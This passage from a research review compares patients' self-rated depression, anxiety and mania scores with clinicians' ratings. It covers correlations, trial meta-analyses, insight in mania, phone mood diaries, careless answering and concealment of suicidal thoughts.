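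Samples with mixed severity give higher correlations. In *The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 vs. the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the PHQ-9 correlated 0.75 with the HAM-D in 1,741 patients at 15 Chinese hospitals, some of them in remission. (The abstract gives 0.72, but the paper's table lists that figure for a six-item version of the HAM-D.) In *Repeated Digitized Assessment of Risk and Symptom Profiles During Inpatient Treatment*, the BDI and the HAM-D correlated 0.69 in 216 inpatients with mood disorders, and neither age nor sex changed how the two scores were related.

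| Source | Patients | Scales | Correlation | Limits of agreement (z-scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furukawa and colleagues | Trial patients before treatment | HAM-D, BDI | 0.37 | ±2.2 |
| Rubene-Kesele and colleagues | Trial patients before treatment | HAM-D, BDI-II | 0.38 | ±2.2 |
| Keller and colleagues | Adolescents at admission | Interview scale, BDI-II | 0.40 | ±2.1 |
| Seemüller and colleagues | Inpatients at a random visit | HAM-D, BDI | 0.58 | ±1.8 |
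| *Repeated Digitized Assessment* | Inpatients with mood disorders | HAM-D, BDI | 0.69 | ±1.5 |
| Furukawa and colleagues | Trial patients after treatment | HAM-D, BDI | 0.73 | ±1.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | Patients in and out of episodes | HAM-D, PHQ-9 | 0.75 | ±1.4 |

The limits in the last column come from the correlations and are in units of each sample's own standard deviation. That standard deviation is smaller when everyone is severely ill, so the limits at the top of the table look worse than they would in raw points. For the same reason, a correlation of 0.75 between software and clinicians in a mixed sample may be no better than one of 0.45 among patients entering a trial.

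### Cut-offs that don't line up

Patients and clinicians can rank people similarly and still put them in different severity categories. In Ma and colleagues' sample, the correlation was 0.75, but kappa for the severity category was only 0.25. Kappa was 0.48 for classifying people as depressed or not depressed, using cut-offs of 10 on the PHQ-9 and 17 on the HAM-D.

Much of this comes from where each scale's severe category begins. Ma and colleagues counted a PHQ-9 score of 15 or more as severe, and the average patient scored 15.4. On the HAM-D, the cutoff was 24 and the average score was 18.2. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about half of the patients would be severe by questionnaire and about a quarter by interview, even if both scales ranked the patients in the same order.

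Furukawa and colleagues' conversion table matches HAM-D scores of 10, 20 and 30 to BDI-II scores of about 13, 32 and 50, and a 10-point improvement on the HAM-D to one of about 16 points on the BDI-II. These are typical equivalents for a group. They correct for the scales' different cut-offs, but a converted score is a poor estimate of how a particular patient would have answered the BDI-II, especially before treatment.

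### Average effects in psychotherapy trials

Trials test whether treated patients do better than untreated ones, so the relevant comparison is between the treatment effects measured by self-reports and by clinician ratings. The fullest evidence comes from *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression* (Miguel, Harrer and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 91 randomized trials with 7,250 participants. Every trial measured depression with at least one scale of each kind. For each scale, Miguel and colleagues calculated Hedges' g, which is the difference between the therapy and control groups after treatment, divided by the standard deviation.

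The average effect was 0.87 by clinicians' ratings and 0.75 by self-report. The difference of 0.12 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.21, and it amounts to half of the 0.24 that Miguel and colleagues had set as the threshold for clinical relevance. They then repeated the comparison in subsets of the trials:

| Trials | Clinician effect minus self-report effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
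| All 91 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Masked clinicians (74 trials) | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| Unmasked clinicians, or masking not reported (17 trials) | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.43 |
| General adult samples | 0.00 | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| Specific populations | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| BDI and HAM-D only | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 |

The specific populations included older adults, women with depression around childbirth, and people with physical illnesses. These trials often used questionnaires written for the group in question, such as the Geriatric Depression Scale and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale. Without the results from those two questionnaires, the overall difference shrank to 0.05. Miguel and colleagues leave open whether the questionnaires or the patients are responsible. They call the difference of 0.20 in these trials probably clinically meaningful, although it is below their threshold.

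Patients reported a slightly smaller effect than masked clinicians saw, which is surprising. Patients in psychotherapy trials know whether they received therapy, so researchers have often assumed that self-report exaggerates the benefit. A hopeful patient may really feel better or may only answer more cheerfully, and a disappointed patient on a waiting list may do the opposite, all of which would raise the self-reported effect. The smaller effect doesn't prove that patients' answers were unbiased, since clinicians may also have been too generous, but it does make it hard to dismiss self-report just because patients knew whether they had received therapy.

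Cuijpers, Li and colleagues (2010) found a larger difference in an earlier meta-analysis of 48 trials with 2,462 participants, *Self-reported versus clinician-rated symptoms of depression as outcome measures in psychotherapy research*. Clinicians' ratings gave an effect 0.20 larger than self-report did (0.10 to 0.30), and 0.15 larger when the comparison used only the HAM-D and the BDI (0.03 to 0.27). The researchers concluded that the two kinds of measure are not equivalent and that trials should probably include both.

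Miguel and colleagues added 43 newer trials, and the average difference fell from 0.20 to 0.12. If every trial counts equally and the change in statistical method had no effect, the newer trials must have averaged a difference of about 0.03. Miguel and colleagues suggest that newer trials mask their raters more often. This may explain part of the drop, but it can't explain all of it, because the difference in trials with masked clinicians was still 0.10.

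Both meta-analyses cover psychotherapy, so these differences shouldn't be applied to placebo-controlled drug trials, where the patients are masked too. Miguel and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as low. The prediction intervals, which estimate where a new trial's result would fall, were wide and included zero.

### How much masking changes the ratings

Miguel and colleagues' data weakly support their inference that unmasked clinicians overestimate the benefit of therapy to some extent. Only 17 trials were in the unmasked group, and 13 of those didn't mention masking, so some of their raters may have been masked. The interval for this group runs from −0.03 to 0.43 and contains the whole interval for the masked group. Miguel and colleagues also fitted 56,734 models with different combinations of trial features to see which features best predicted the difference between raters.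 On a scale from 0 to 1, masking had an importance of 0.28, compared with 0.70 for whether the trial studied a specific population.

Even in a trial that reports masking, assessors may learn which treatment a patient received, for example when the patient mentions "my therapist" in the interview. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* examined 52 trials, of which 44 reported masked assessors. All 18 trials that relied on ratings by clinicians or other assessors were among the 44, but five of these did not explain how they kept the assessors masked. If some raters reported as masked knew or guessed the treatment, the comparison between masked and unmasked trials would understate the effect of masking.

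### Why averages agree when individuals don't

If half of the patients in a trial rate themselves one standard deviation worse than the clinician does, and the other half one standard deviation better, the average gap is zero even though the two ratings disagree badly for every patient. Real gaps are less uniform, but most of them cancel out in the same way.

Individual disagreements between patients' and clinicians' ratings cancel more fully in larger trials. If the gap between the ratings has a standard deviation of 0.75, as in Keller and colleagues' adolescents, these disagreements would typically shift the difference between the two scales' effects by only about 0.17 in a trial with 40 patients in each group. With 7,250 patients divided evenly between therapy and control, the shift would be about 0.02.

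Trial results can also hide a consistent gap between patients' and clinicians' ratings. If every patient in both the therapy and control groups rates their depression five points higher than the clinician does, the difference between the groups stays the same. The gap changes the treatment effect only if it is larger in one group than in the other. A meta-analysis of treatment effects can therefore show that the choice of rater rarely changes a trial's conclusion about a treatment, but it can't show that one patient's questionnaire could replace an interview.

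Two interviews of the same patient can also produce different scores. In *Administering the MADRS by telephone or face-to-face*, patients had two MADRS interviews. The average scores differed by half a point, but the limits of agreement ran from −14.3 to 13.3 on a 60-point scale. Much of the disagreement came from the limited precision of the MADRS, whether interviewers gave it by telephone or face-to-face. So some of the gap between a patient's score and a clinician's would remain even if a second clinician did the rating instead of the patient.

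### A study in which the two scales disagreed

Small studies don't benefit much from this cancellation. *Symptom Trajectories and Attendance in Face-to-Face and Online Psychiatric Follow-Up* followed 120 adults with major depression in Ankara for six months. Half chose to see the psychiatrist in person and half by video. The video group was less depressed at the start (average HAM-D score 24.4, against 26.8), so the researchers adjusted for starting scores.

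At the fourth follow-up session, about 16 weeks in, adjusted HAM-D scores were 0.47 points lower in the online group, with a confidence interval from 1.71 lower to 0.77 higher, so there was no clear difference between the groups. The patients also filled in an eight-item depression questionnaire, scored so that the general population has a standard deviation of 10. On this scale, the online group scored 2.52 points lower, with an interval from 4.56 to 0.48 lower. Someone who read only the questionnaire results from that session would conclude that online patients were doing better, which the HAM-D results don't clearly show.

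The conflict between the scales is smaller than it looks, because both favored the online group. The researchers did not test whether the two results differed. The questionnaire showed no clear difference between the groups at the first or sixth session, and over the whole six months, neither scale showed that the groups had improved at different rates. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so one significant result could easily be chance. A single psychiatrist who knew which patients were online gave all the HAM-D ratings, which weakens those results too. The study is a good reason not to choose the scale after seeing the results, but it doesn't show which scale was right.

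### Anxiety

There is much less evidence for anxiety. The usual pair of scales for general anxiety is the GAD-7 and the HAM-A. *A longitudinal analysis of the relationship between emotional symptoms and cognitive function* cites a correlation of 0.85 between them, from Ruiz and colleagues' earlier work in patients with depression or anxiety. In *Cultural adaptation into Spanish of the generalized anxiety disorder-7 (GAD-7) scale*, the GAD-7 identified people with generalized anxiety about as well as the HAM-A did, with AUCs of 0.957 and 0.970. But about half of that sample had the disorder and half didn't, and those groups are easy to tell apart. Two scales can both separate them well and still disagree about how anxious a particular patient is.

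A small study of COVID-19 patients found much worse agreement. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The Gaps Between the Self and Professional Evaluation in Mental Health Assessment*, assessed 58 people with mild to moderate infections in a Beijing hospital in June 2020. The Self-Rating Anxiety Scale identified no cases of anxiety, while psychiatrists using the HAM-A identified 12. Kappa is exactly zero here, because when one method identifies no cases, its agreement with the other is no better than chance.

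Yet the patients' average scores were close relative to each scale's range. The average questionnaire score of 31.8, on a standard scale from 25 to 100, was 9% of the way up, and the average HAM-A score of 4.2 was 7% of the way up. The cut-offs were much further apart. A patient had to score a third of the way up the questionnaire to count as anxious, but only an eighth of the way up the HAM-A, because Liu and colleagues used a cut-off of 7, well below the usual 18. For depression the difference was reversed, with 24 cases by questionnaire and 16 by the psychiatrists' HAM-D ratings. With 58 patients and cut-offs like these, the study can't show that anxious people generally under-report.

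Treatment trials for anxiety offer only scattered comparisons of patients' and clinicians' ratings. *Efficacy of Silexan in patients with anxiety disorders* pooled placebo-controlled trials of a lavender oil capsule and found a self-rated effect of 0.27 standard deviations. The trial with the weakest result on the clinician-rated HAM-A had a nearly average result by self-rating, so how successful that trial looked depended on the scale.

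Direct comparisons in panic disorder are scarcer still. Anyone estimating the gap in anxiety should be wary of the 0.85 correlation between the GAD-7 and the HAM-A, because it comes from a single earlier study and a correlation doesn't measure whether one rating is consistently higher than the other. It is safer to assume the wider limits found in depression until someone measures the gap in a large sample of anxious patients.

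## What gap to expect in mania

Patients' and clinicians' ratings agree less closely in mania than in depression. In *Feasibility and accuracy of the ASERT digital questionnaire in mood tracking*, Lynch, Harmata and colleagues (2025) compared a ten-question patient survey with clinicians' ratings from the same day in 61 people with bipolar disorder. The correlation was 0.81 for depression (with the MADRS) and 0.50 for mania (with the Young scale). These figures imply limits of agreement of roughly ±1.2 standard deviations for depression and ±2.0 for mania. Poor insight explains only part of the wider gap in mania. The two mania scales also cover different symptoms, and few of the people in these studies were manic.

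### Why patients may not notice mania

People tend to know that something is wrong when they are depressed, because depression is unpleasant, but mania can feel good. Regeer, Kupka and colleagues (2015), in *Low self-recognition and awareness of past hypomanic and manic episodes*, interviewed 40 people from the Dutch general population who had met the criteria for bipolar disorder at some point in their lives. Of these, 33 recognized their depressive episodes, but only 9 recognized an episode of mania or hypomania (its milder form). Of the 31 who did not, 14 described those periods as pleasant and productive, 5 attributed them to personality, and 5 to circumstances such as a death or a birth.

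People with more severe episodes weren't much better at recognizing them. Fourteen of the 40 people had bipolar I disorder, the type with full manic episodes, and seven of them had been in hospital for one. Only three of the 14 recognized a past episode, so at least four people had been in hospital for an episode they did not recognize.

Yet the same 40 people readily reported the symptoms when interviewers asked about them one at a time. Thirty-nine reported elevated mood, 34 increased activity and 26 a reduced need for sleep. A questionnaire only requires patients to report symptoms, not to call them an illness. The study can't show how many people with mania can do this, because the diagnosis depended on what people told the interviewer, and anyone who denied the symptoms would not have been among the 40. Most of the 40 were also well when interviewed and were describing past symptoms.

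### Measuring insight during an episode

Chang and Huang (2025), in *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, studied 52 inpatients in Taiwan and found that those with more severe mania had less insight. For one of their two measures of insight, the Insight Scale for Affective Disorders, the researchers rated how aware each patient was of the illness and its symptoms. Higher scores on this scale mean poorer insight, and the total correlated 0.81 with the Young Mania Rating Scale.

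That figure exaggerates the link. Each item on the insight scale scores 0 if the symptom is absent, 1 if the patient is fully aware of it and 5 if the patient is unaware of it. A patient who is fully aware of ten manic symptoms therefore gets a worse score than a patient with none. The second measure, the Self-Appraisal of Illness Questionnaire, avoids this problem. Patients fill it in themselves, and it covers matters such as whether they need treatment. Its correlation with the Young total was −0.35 after adjustment for cognitive test scores. Part of that correlation arises because the Young scale includes its own insight item, which correlated −0.59 with the questionnaire.

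Severe mania therefore probably reduces insight, but less consistently than a correlation of 0.81 suggests. The patients were also past the worst of their symptoms, because Chang and Huang waited until they could cooperate with an interview. This was on average 22 days into their stay, and the average Young score was 12.9, well below the 20 that trials usually require. Chang and Huang also suspect that patients with the poorest insight were less willing to take part.

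Earlier studies that Chang and Huang cite found that patients' insight improves as manic symptoms subside, and that it is poorer during mania than during depression or remission. Self-ratings may therefore become more trustworthy during treatment, and part of any change in the gap between self-ratings and clinician ratings may come from a change in insight rather than in symptoms.

Another instrument, the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale, has 15 self-report items on how far people reflect on their unusual experiences and how certain they are of their beliefs. Engh, Friis and colleagues (2007), in *Measuring cognitive insight in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*, gave it to 92 people with bipolar disorder and found that its two subscales were internally consistent. But any self-report measure of insight is awkward because it requires people with poor insight to rate their own insight.

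### The case for self-rating

Altman, who developed the Altman scale, argued in a 1998 review that patients with little insight can still rate themselves. *Sleep disturbance as a marker of postpartum psychosis risk* lists the scale's five items as elevated mood, self-confidence, need for sleep, talkativeness and activity. Altman's argument is plausible because someone who thinks they have never been better can answer all five honestly and still score the maximum of 20.

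The 1997 validation study partly supports him. Patients completed *The Altman Self-Rating Mania Scale* while off medication and again after treatment. The 34 manic patients scored higher than the 71 patients with other diagnoses, and their scores fell with treatment. The scale's mania score correlated 0.72 and 0.77 with two clinician-rated mania scales, well above the 0.50 in Lynch and colleagues' study, probably in part because the sample was more varied. Patients and clinicians still gave significantly different severity ratings for some symptoms, and only 10 manic patients took part in the test of test-retest reliability.

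A later review by Meyer, Crist and colleagues (2020), *Are existing self-ratings of acute manic symptoms in adults reliable and valid?*, found 55 papers on 16 self-rating scales, which ranged from single questions to questionnaires with more than 40 items. Only three scales had reliability or validity data from more than three independent studies: the Altman scale, the Internal State Scale and the Self-Report Manic Inventory. Meyer and colleagues call all three promising for clinical use. However, most of the studies tested validity by comparing the average scores of groups in different mood states, which gives little information about individual patients. Only some correlated self-ratings with clinicians' ratings. The reviewers also wanted more evidence that the scales detect change before trials use them as outcome measures.

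### Symptoms that only the clinician's scale counts

Some of the gap would exist even if every patient had perfect insight. Six of the Young scale's 11 items (irritability, aggressive behavior, sexual interest, disordered thought, appearance and insight), worth 32 of its 60 points, have no counterpart on the Altman scale. A patient could score 24 on the Young scale from irritability, aggression, disordered thought and lack of insight alone, which is enough to enter most trials, yet answer the Altman scale truthfully and score zero.

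Lynch and colleagues' survey had no questions about psychotic symptoms, and several participants who reported hearing voices had high scores on the clinician-rated Young Mania Rating Scale but low self-rated mania.

The Young scale also uses the clinician's observations, which count for more than the patient's account, according to *Resilience and Attachment in Patients with Major Depressive Disorder and Bipolar Disorder*. Self-completed versions are therefore a doubtful substitute, as they are for the HAM-D. *Using Wearable Device and Machine Learning to Predict Mood Symptoms*, for example, had patients rate themselves on the Young scale every week in a phone app.

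### Phone and computer diaries

Daily mood diaries provide much of the evidence on self-rated mania. Faurholt-Jepsen, Munkholm and colleagues (2016), in *Electronic self-monitoring of mood using IT platforms in adult patients*, reviewed seven articles that compared electronic diaries with clinicians' scales. Self-rated mood matched the clinician's depression score in all six articles that tested it, but matched the Young mania score in only two of seven. The correlations below come from that review and omit minus signs, which only reflect that low mood scores mean depression.

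| Diary | Patients | Correlation for depression | Correlation for mania |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoRecord (home computer) | 80 outpatients | 0.68 | Not significant |
| ChronoRecord | The same 80, plus 27 inpatients | Not tested | 0.83 |
| PRISM (handheld computer) | 10 outpatients | 0.84 | Not significant |
| Smartphone diary, at the start | 18 outpatients | 0.57 | Not significant |
| Smartphone diary, at six weeks | 18 outpatients | 0.54 | 0.52 |
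| MONARCA (smartphone) | 17 outpatients | Significant, no correlation given | Not significant |
| Personal Life-Chart app | 54 outpatients | 0.60 to 0.62 | 0.17 to 0.39 |

The evidence is less one-sided than a count of two out of seven suggests. Two of the five failures are articles about the same 80 patients, and the other three studies had 10, 18 and 17 patients. With 10 patients, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. However, one of the two successes, the Personal Life-Chart app, had weak correlations of 0.17 to 0.39.

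That app may have done better than those numbers suggest. *Validation of life-charts documented with the personal life-chart app* found a high correlation between the Young score and patients' ratings of how much manic symptoms impaired their functioning. Patients' mood ratings correlated less strongly with the Young score, and significantly only among English speakers. So it may help to ask patients how much their symptoms interfere with daily life, as well as how high they feel. None of the patients recorded severely incapacitating mania, so the study offers little evidence about the worst episodes.

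In *Mood, activity, and sleep measured via daily smartphone-based self-monitoring in young patients*, Melbye, Stanislaus and colleagues (2020) followed 105 young people with newly diagnosed bipolar disorder, 24 of their unaffected relatives and 77 healthy controls. Each day, participants rated on their phones how good or bad the day had been, from −3 to 3. The researchers averaged these ratings over the day of each clinical interview and the three days before it. A HAM-D depression score 10 points higher went with a mood rating 1.1 points lower. The Young mania score was not significantly associated with self-rated mood.

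The question was part of the problem, because a high rating usually meant an ordinary good day and could hardly indicate mania. The analysis pooled all three groups, and healthy controls rated their days much better than patients did, at 1.7 on average against 0.4. Melbye and colleagues recognize this problem. They also had few interviews with patients who were manic at the time. The patients' median Young score was 3, and it was hard to get them to come in during severe episodes.

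Other work on the same phone system suggests the opposite. *Study protocol*, the plan for a trial with relatives of bipolar patients, cites earlier results in which daily mood ratings correlated "highly" with both the HAM-D mood item and the Young scale. But it gives only p-values, which are evidence that a correlation isn't zero but don't measure its size.

Reviews haven't settled the matter. Astill Wright, Bakstein and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of active and passive ambulatory assessment measures and mood monitoring*, collected 487 performance statistics from 42 studies of mood monitoring in bipolar disorder, but the measures were too different to combine. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2021) reviewed 13 articles in *Mobile App–Based Self-Report Questionnaires for the Assessment and Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*. They concluded that phone questionnaires are valid for patients whose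 mood is normal, but that it is unclear whether they can detect an acute episode, when a clinic would need them most.

### The trouble with testing outpatients

In most of these studies, hardly anyone was manic. *Longitudinal Digital Mood Charting in Bipolar Disorder* (Bauer, Glenn and colleagues, 2023) summarizes 20 years of ChronoRecord data, with 138,246 days of ratings from 609 outpatients. Patients rated themselves in the hypomanic range on 6.6% of days and in the manic range on 0.8%. At those rates, a sample of 80 outpatients would have about five hypomanic people and fewer than one manic person on any given day.

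These percentages come from self-ratings, so they would be too low if patients miss their own mania or stop charting when they are ill. They can also be too high. The 51 patients with unipolar depression, who by definition have never been manic, rated themselves in the hypomanic range on 9.4% of days, more often than patients with bipolar I (7.7%) or bipolar II (4.5%). In training, each patient had set the top of the scale at the most manic state they had ever experienced. For someone who has never been manic, that is probably a very good mood. The same rating can therefore mean different things for different patients.

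As in depression trials, a narrow range of scores weakens the correlation even if patients rate themselves just as accurately. Suppose self-ratings correlate 0.70 with the Young scale in a varied group whose Young scores have a standard deviation of 10. If outpatients whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 fill in the same questionnaire, and patients' errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to about 0.37. In a study with 18 patients, a correlation of that size would fail to reach statistical significance about two times out of three, and researchers might well attribute this to poor insight.

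This happened in real data from ChronoRecord. The first study, of 80 outpatients, found no link between ChronoRecord ratings and the Young scale. *Self-reporting software for bipolar disorder* (Bauer, Wilson and colleagues, 2008) then added 57 ratings from 27 inpatients with mania, and the correlation became significant, at 0.83. The software and most of the patients were the same in both analyses.

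The second result can mislead too. Pooling very ill people with mostly well people produces a high correlation as long as patients can tell the two states apart. That correlation doesn't show that self-ratings can distinguish moderate from severe mania, and the sample leaves out anyone too ill or unwilling to use the software. Better evidence would come from a large group of currently manic patients who rate themselves on the same day as a masked clinician rates them.

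Lynch and colleagues' follow-up is weak evidence that range matters. They telephoned participants whose weekly self-ratings had moved several points from baseline and repeated the clinician's scale. Among these people, the correlation was 0.67 for mania and 0.62 for depression. The groups were small, however, and included only people who had reported a change.

### Sleep and activity

If patients can report some manic symptoms better than others, sleep is the best candidate. In Melbye and colleagues' study, each extra point on the Young sleep item was associated with about 30 minutes less self-recorded sleep (confidence interval 16 to 44 minutes). Self-rated activity also rose with the Young activity item, by 0.21 points per point, but the confidence interval nearly reached zero (0.02 to 0.39). Talkativeness on the Young scale had no significant link with self-rated activity, but participants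 did not rate their talking directly.

Agreement between patients and clinicians on sleep is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because clinicians in outpatient interviews usually learn about sleep by asking the patient. This agreement may also weaken in severe illness. Among Chang and Huang's inpatients, those with worse scores on the Young sleep item were less likely to think they needed treatment (a correlation of −0.45). A person can still record a bedtime correctly while seeing nothing wrong with it, which is a good reason to ask for hours of sleep instead of whether sleep is a problem. On present evidence, sleep is a reasonable item to rely on in mild illness and activity is a weaker one, but nobody has shown that either is reliable in full mania.

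### A low score does not rule out mania

At face value, the Altman scale's published sensitivity of 85.5% means that about one manic patient in seven scores below the cut-off. How reassuring a low score is depends on how likely mania was beforehand. For an outpatient picked at random, with a 7.4% chance of being manic or hypomanic, a low score reduces the chance to about 1%. If a spouse has called the clinic about a week of sleepless nights and wild spending, the chance beforehand is more like 50%, and a low score only reduces it to 14%.

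Even 14% is probably too low for such a patient, because the sensitivity estimate comes from people who agreed to fill in a questionnaire for a study. If sensitivity were 60% among patients with little insight, which is a guess, the remaining chance of mania would be 31%. For the random outpatient, a high score raises the chance of mania only to about 35%, so most high scores in routine monitoring would be false alarms, though they would still deserve a phone call.

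Software should not treat a missing entry as a sign of health. One of Lynch and colleagues' participants missed a survey because of a hospital stay. Their system also telephoned only people whose self-ratings had changed, so it would never have checked on a manic patient who reported feeling the same as usual. Of the 19 people who came back for a second visit, 13 had a large change in the depression score alone, two had changes in both scores, and none had a change in the mania score alone. This design makes it impossible to tell whether isolated mania was rare or the system missed it.

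## What distorts a patient's own rating

A manic patient with little insight can answer every question honestly and still be wrong. Personality, physical illness, memory and carelessness can also distort honest answers. Other patients knowingly give false answers, for instance because they fear a hospital admission or want a disability payment.

A clinician can correct some of a patient's honest errors by asking follow-up questions, which creates a gap between their ratings. Patients who lie on a questionnaire will usually tell the clinician the same story, so the two scores may agree and both be wrong. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a patient has been truthful.

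### Personality and habits of thought

Ma, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Discrepancies between self-rated depression and observed depression severity*, compared self-rated PHQ-9 scores with clinician-rated HAM-D scores in 691 depressed patients. They standardized both scores and set aside 270 patients whose two scores were within half a standard deviation of each other. Of the rest, 221 had a higher self-rating and 200 had a higher clinician rating. The traits that separated these two groups included neuroticism (a lasting tendency to worry and feel negative emotions) and dysfunctional attitudes (rigid beliefs, such as that a person without success is worthless).

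| Trait | Odds ratio for a self-higher gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High neuroticism | 7.08 | 1.47 to 34.08 |
| Working professional | 2.89 | 1.67 to 5.00 |
| Dysfunctional attitudes | 1.01 | 1.00 to 1.02 |
| Average extraversion | 0.59 | 0.37 to 0.95 |
| High extraversion | 0.48 | 0.24 to 0.98 |

Neuroticism has the largest odds ratio but by far the widest interval, so its effect could be anywhere from modest to very large. The odds ratio for dysfunctional attitudes looks negligible, probably because it is the effect of a single point on a long questionnaire. If so, a 30-point difference would raise the odds by about a third.

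Half a standard deviation is a small gap to count as disagreement. If both scales had a reliability of 0.85, measurement error alone would put about 36% of patients beyond it, so many of the 421 patients in the two groups probably had no real disagreement with their clinician. That would make the associations look weaker than they are. A bigger worry is that neuroticism is also normally measured by questionnaire. Someone who habitually picks the more severe answer will score high on both neuroticism and the PHQ-9, and this habit alone would link neuroticism to the gap. The odds ratios also can't show which rater was wrong. Anxious, introverted patients may exaggerate, or they may suffer more than a clinician can see in half an hour.

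In a study of 177 adult outpatients with major depression who were about to start a trial of two psychotherapies, women and patients who ruminated more (dwelt repeatedly on their problems) tended to rate themselves worse than clinicians did on two questionnaires. Younger patients and those with melancholic depression, a form marked by a near-total loss of pleasure, did so only on the BDI-II. Patients whom clinicians rated as more severe were also more likely to rate themselves worse than clinicians did. This is odd because subtracting one standardized score from the other would by itself push the association the other way, so the result may depend on how the researchers calculated the gap between the ratings. Ma, Kang and colleagues do not report a sex difference.

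The finding on age has more support. *Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression* cites studies in which older depressed people consistently rated their symptoms lower than observers did.

Anxiety may distort a patient's own rating more than depression does. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Associations of Anxiety and Depression and Hypomanic Traits with Self-Informant Discrepancies*, compared the interview answers of 217 adults newly diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with their parents' answers to the same interview about them. The patients rated themselves as worse than their parents did in every area. The gap for hyperactivity and impulsivity was larger in more anxious patients, and depression explained no more of it once the analysis included anxiety. Parents are not clinicians, though, and may not have noticed some symptoms.

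These habits barely show in a single set of answers, because a patient who rates everything slightly worse is still consistent. To detect them, an assessor needs a personality measure or a series of earlier ratings in which the patient always differs from the clinician in the same direction.

### Physical illness

The PHQ-9's items on sleep, tiredness and appetite are together worth up to 9 points. A patient with heart failure could truthfully mark all three "nearly every day" and need only one more point, perhaps for poor concentration, to reach the usual cut-off of 10. The patient's answers would be accurate, but it would be a mistake to attribute the symptoms to depression. Seemüller and colleagues note that disturbed sleep, appetite and weight are not specific to depression.

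Patients will rate their symptoms higher than clinicians do if they count symptoms that a physical illness explains and clinicians leave them out. *The 'discontinuity hypothesis' of depression in later life* suggests that clinicians may be better at excluding these symptoms, which may be why treatments look less effective on questionnaires. This is a guess about why averages differ, with no direct test. Clinicians' scales also contain sleep and weight items, so if a clinician counts every symptom regardless of cause, both ratings will contain the same error and no gap will appear.

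When physical illness raises a patient's score, the added points are in the bodily items, while low mood, loss of interest and guilt stay near zero. Software that keeps only the total score loses this information.

### Remembering two weeks

To answer the PHQ-9, patients have to decide whether a symptom bothered them on several days, more than half the days or nearly every day. Few people keep count, so most probably estimate from how they feel now and the days they remember best, which would inflate the score on a bad morning and lower it on a good one.

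There is little direct evidence on this. *Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression* describes it as common clinical experience that chronically depressed patients recognize an improvement later than the clinicians who see them at intervals. During recovery, these patients would then rate their symptoms as more severe than their clinicians do. But the same pattern would appear if clinicians were too optimistic about their own treatment. Only repeated ratings can show a lag. A daily diary would be a better test, because a researcher could compare a patient's rating of the past two weeks with the 14 daily ratings.

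A long recall period can also make the questionnaire the better record. In a panel discussion published as Harding's *When PHQ-9 Scores Mislead* (2026), the psychiatrist Leslie Citrome described a woman who cried throughout an hour-long examination but scored only 7 on the PHQ-9. The woman explained that the visit itself had upset her. A rater who relied on her tears would have rated her past two weeks as much worse than they were.

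### Careless answering

Someone who answers the PHQ-9 at random will score 13.5 on average, and nearly nine in ten such people will reach the cut-off of 10. Random answers therefore push self-ratings above clinicians' ratings in people who are well or mildly depressed, and below them in a patient whose true score is 24. Someone who ticks the first column all the way down scores zero, which is indistinguishable from an honest report of no symptoms because every item is scored in the same direction.

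*Careless responding detection revisited* describes three signs of random answering. The person may answer two similar questions differently, give a pattern of answers unlike that of most careful respondents, or give one that is improbable under a statistical model of the questionnaire. Person-fit analysis checks for the third sign. The model estimates how severe the person's symptoms are overall, then how likely each answer is at that severity. A patient who marks the rarest and most severe symptoms but denies the common mild ones will fit the model badly.

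Few people seem to answer this way. In *Psychometric properties of the generalized anxiety disorder-7 (GAD-7)*, 99 workers (4.4%) had improbable answer patterns. The cut-off should flag about 2% by chance if the fit index is normally distributed. Poor fit was almost unrelated to sex, age or attitudes to work. In *Alexithymia, self-reported external gain expectations, and overreporting on symptom validity tests*, Dandachi-FitzGerald, Hoes and colleagues (2026) used the consistency scales of a long personality test and dropped 8 of 176 hospital patients (also about 5%) for inattentive answers.

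*Response Inconsistency of Patient-Reported Symptoms as a Predictor of Discrepancy* (Conijn, Emons and colleagues, 2018) tested whether inconsistent answers explain the gap between patients' and clinicians' ratings. It used BDI-II and MADRS scores from 5,959 outpatients and measured inconsistency in the BDI-II answers with person-fit analysis. Patients with less consistent answers tended to have higher BDI-II scores relative to their MADRS scores, but the relationship was weak. Inconsistency also explained almost none of the link between the gap and characteristics such as ethnic origin or cognitive problems.

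Conijn and colleagues conclude that inaccurate self-reports are not a major cause of the gap in outpatients, and that researchers should look at clinicians' biases instead. The first claim is too broad, because the study gives good reason to think that carelessness explains little of the gap but doesn't test for consistent distortion. Person-fit analysis detects answers that are inconsistent with one another. A patient who exaggerates every symptom in proportion, or plays every symptom down, fits the model well, and so does an honest patient with high neuroticism.

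### Hiding suicidal thoughts

Between a third and a half of people with suicidal thoughts appear to hide them from clinicians. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* covers two online surveys, of 2,011 and 2,499 people, in which 37.8% and 37.0% of respondents who had experienced suicidal thoughts had withheld this from their clinician. Among those who had experienced depression, 38.1% and 29.0% had withheld it. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* (Roske, Ragnini and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 51.5% of psychiatric inpatients held back some information about suicidal thoughts during admission. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a finding that 39% of young people with suicidal thoughts had never told their clinician.

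All of these people had told a researcher about their suicidal thoughts. The figures leave out anyone who also hid them from the researcher, so the true rates are probably higher.

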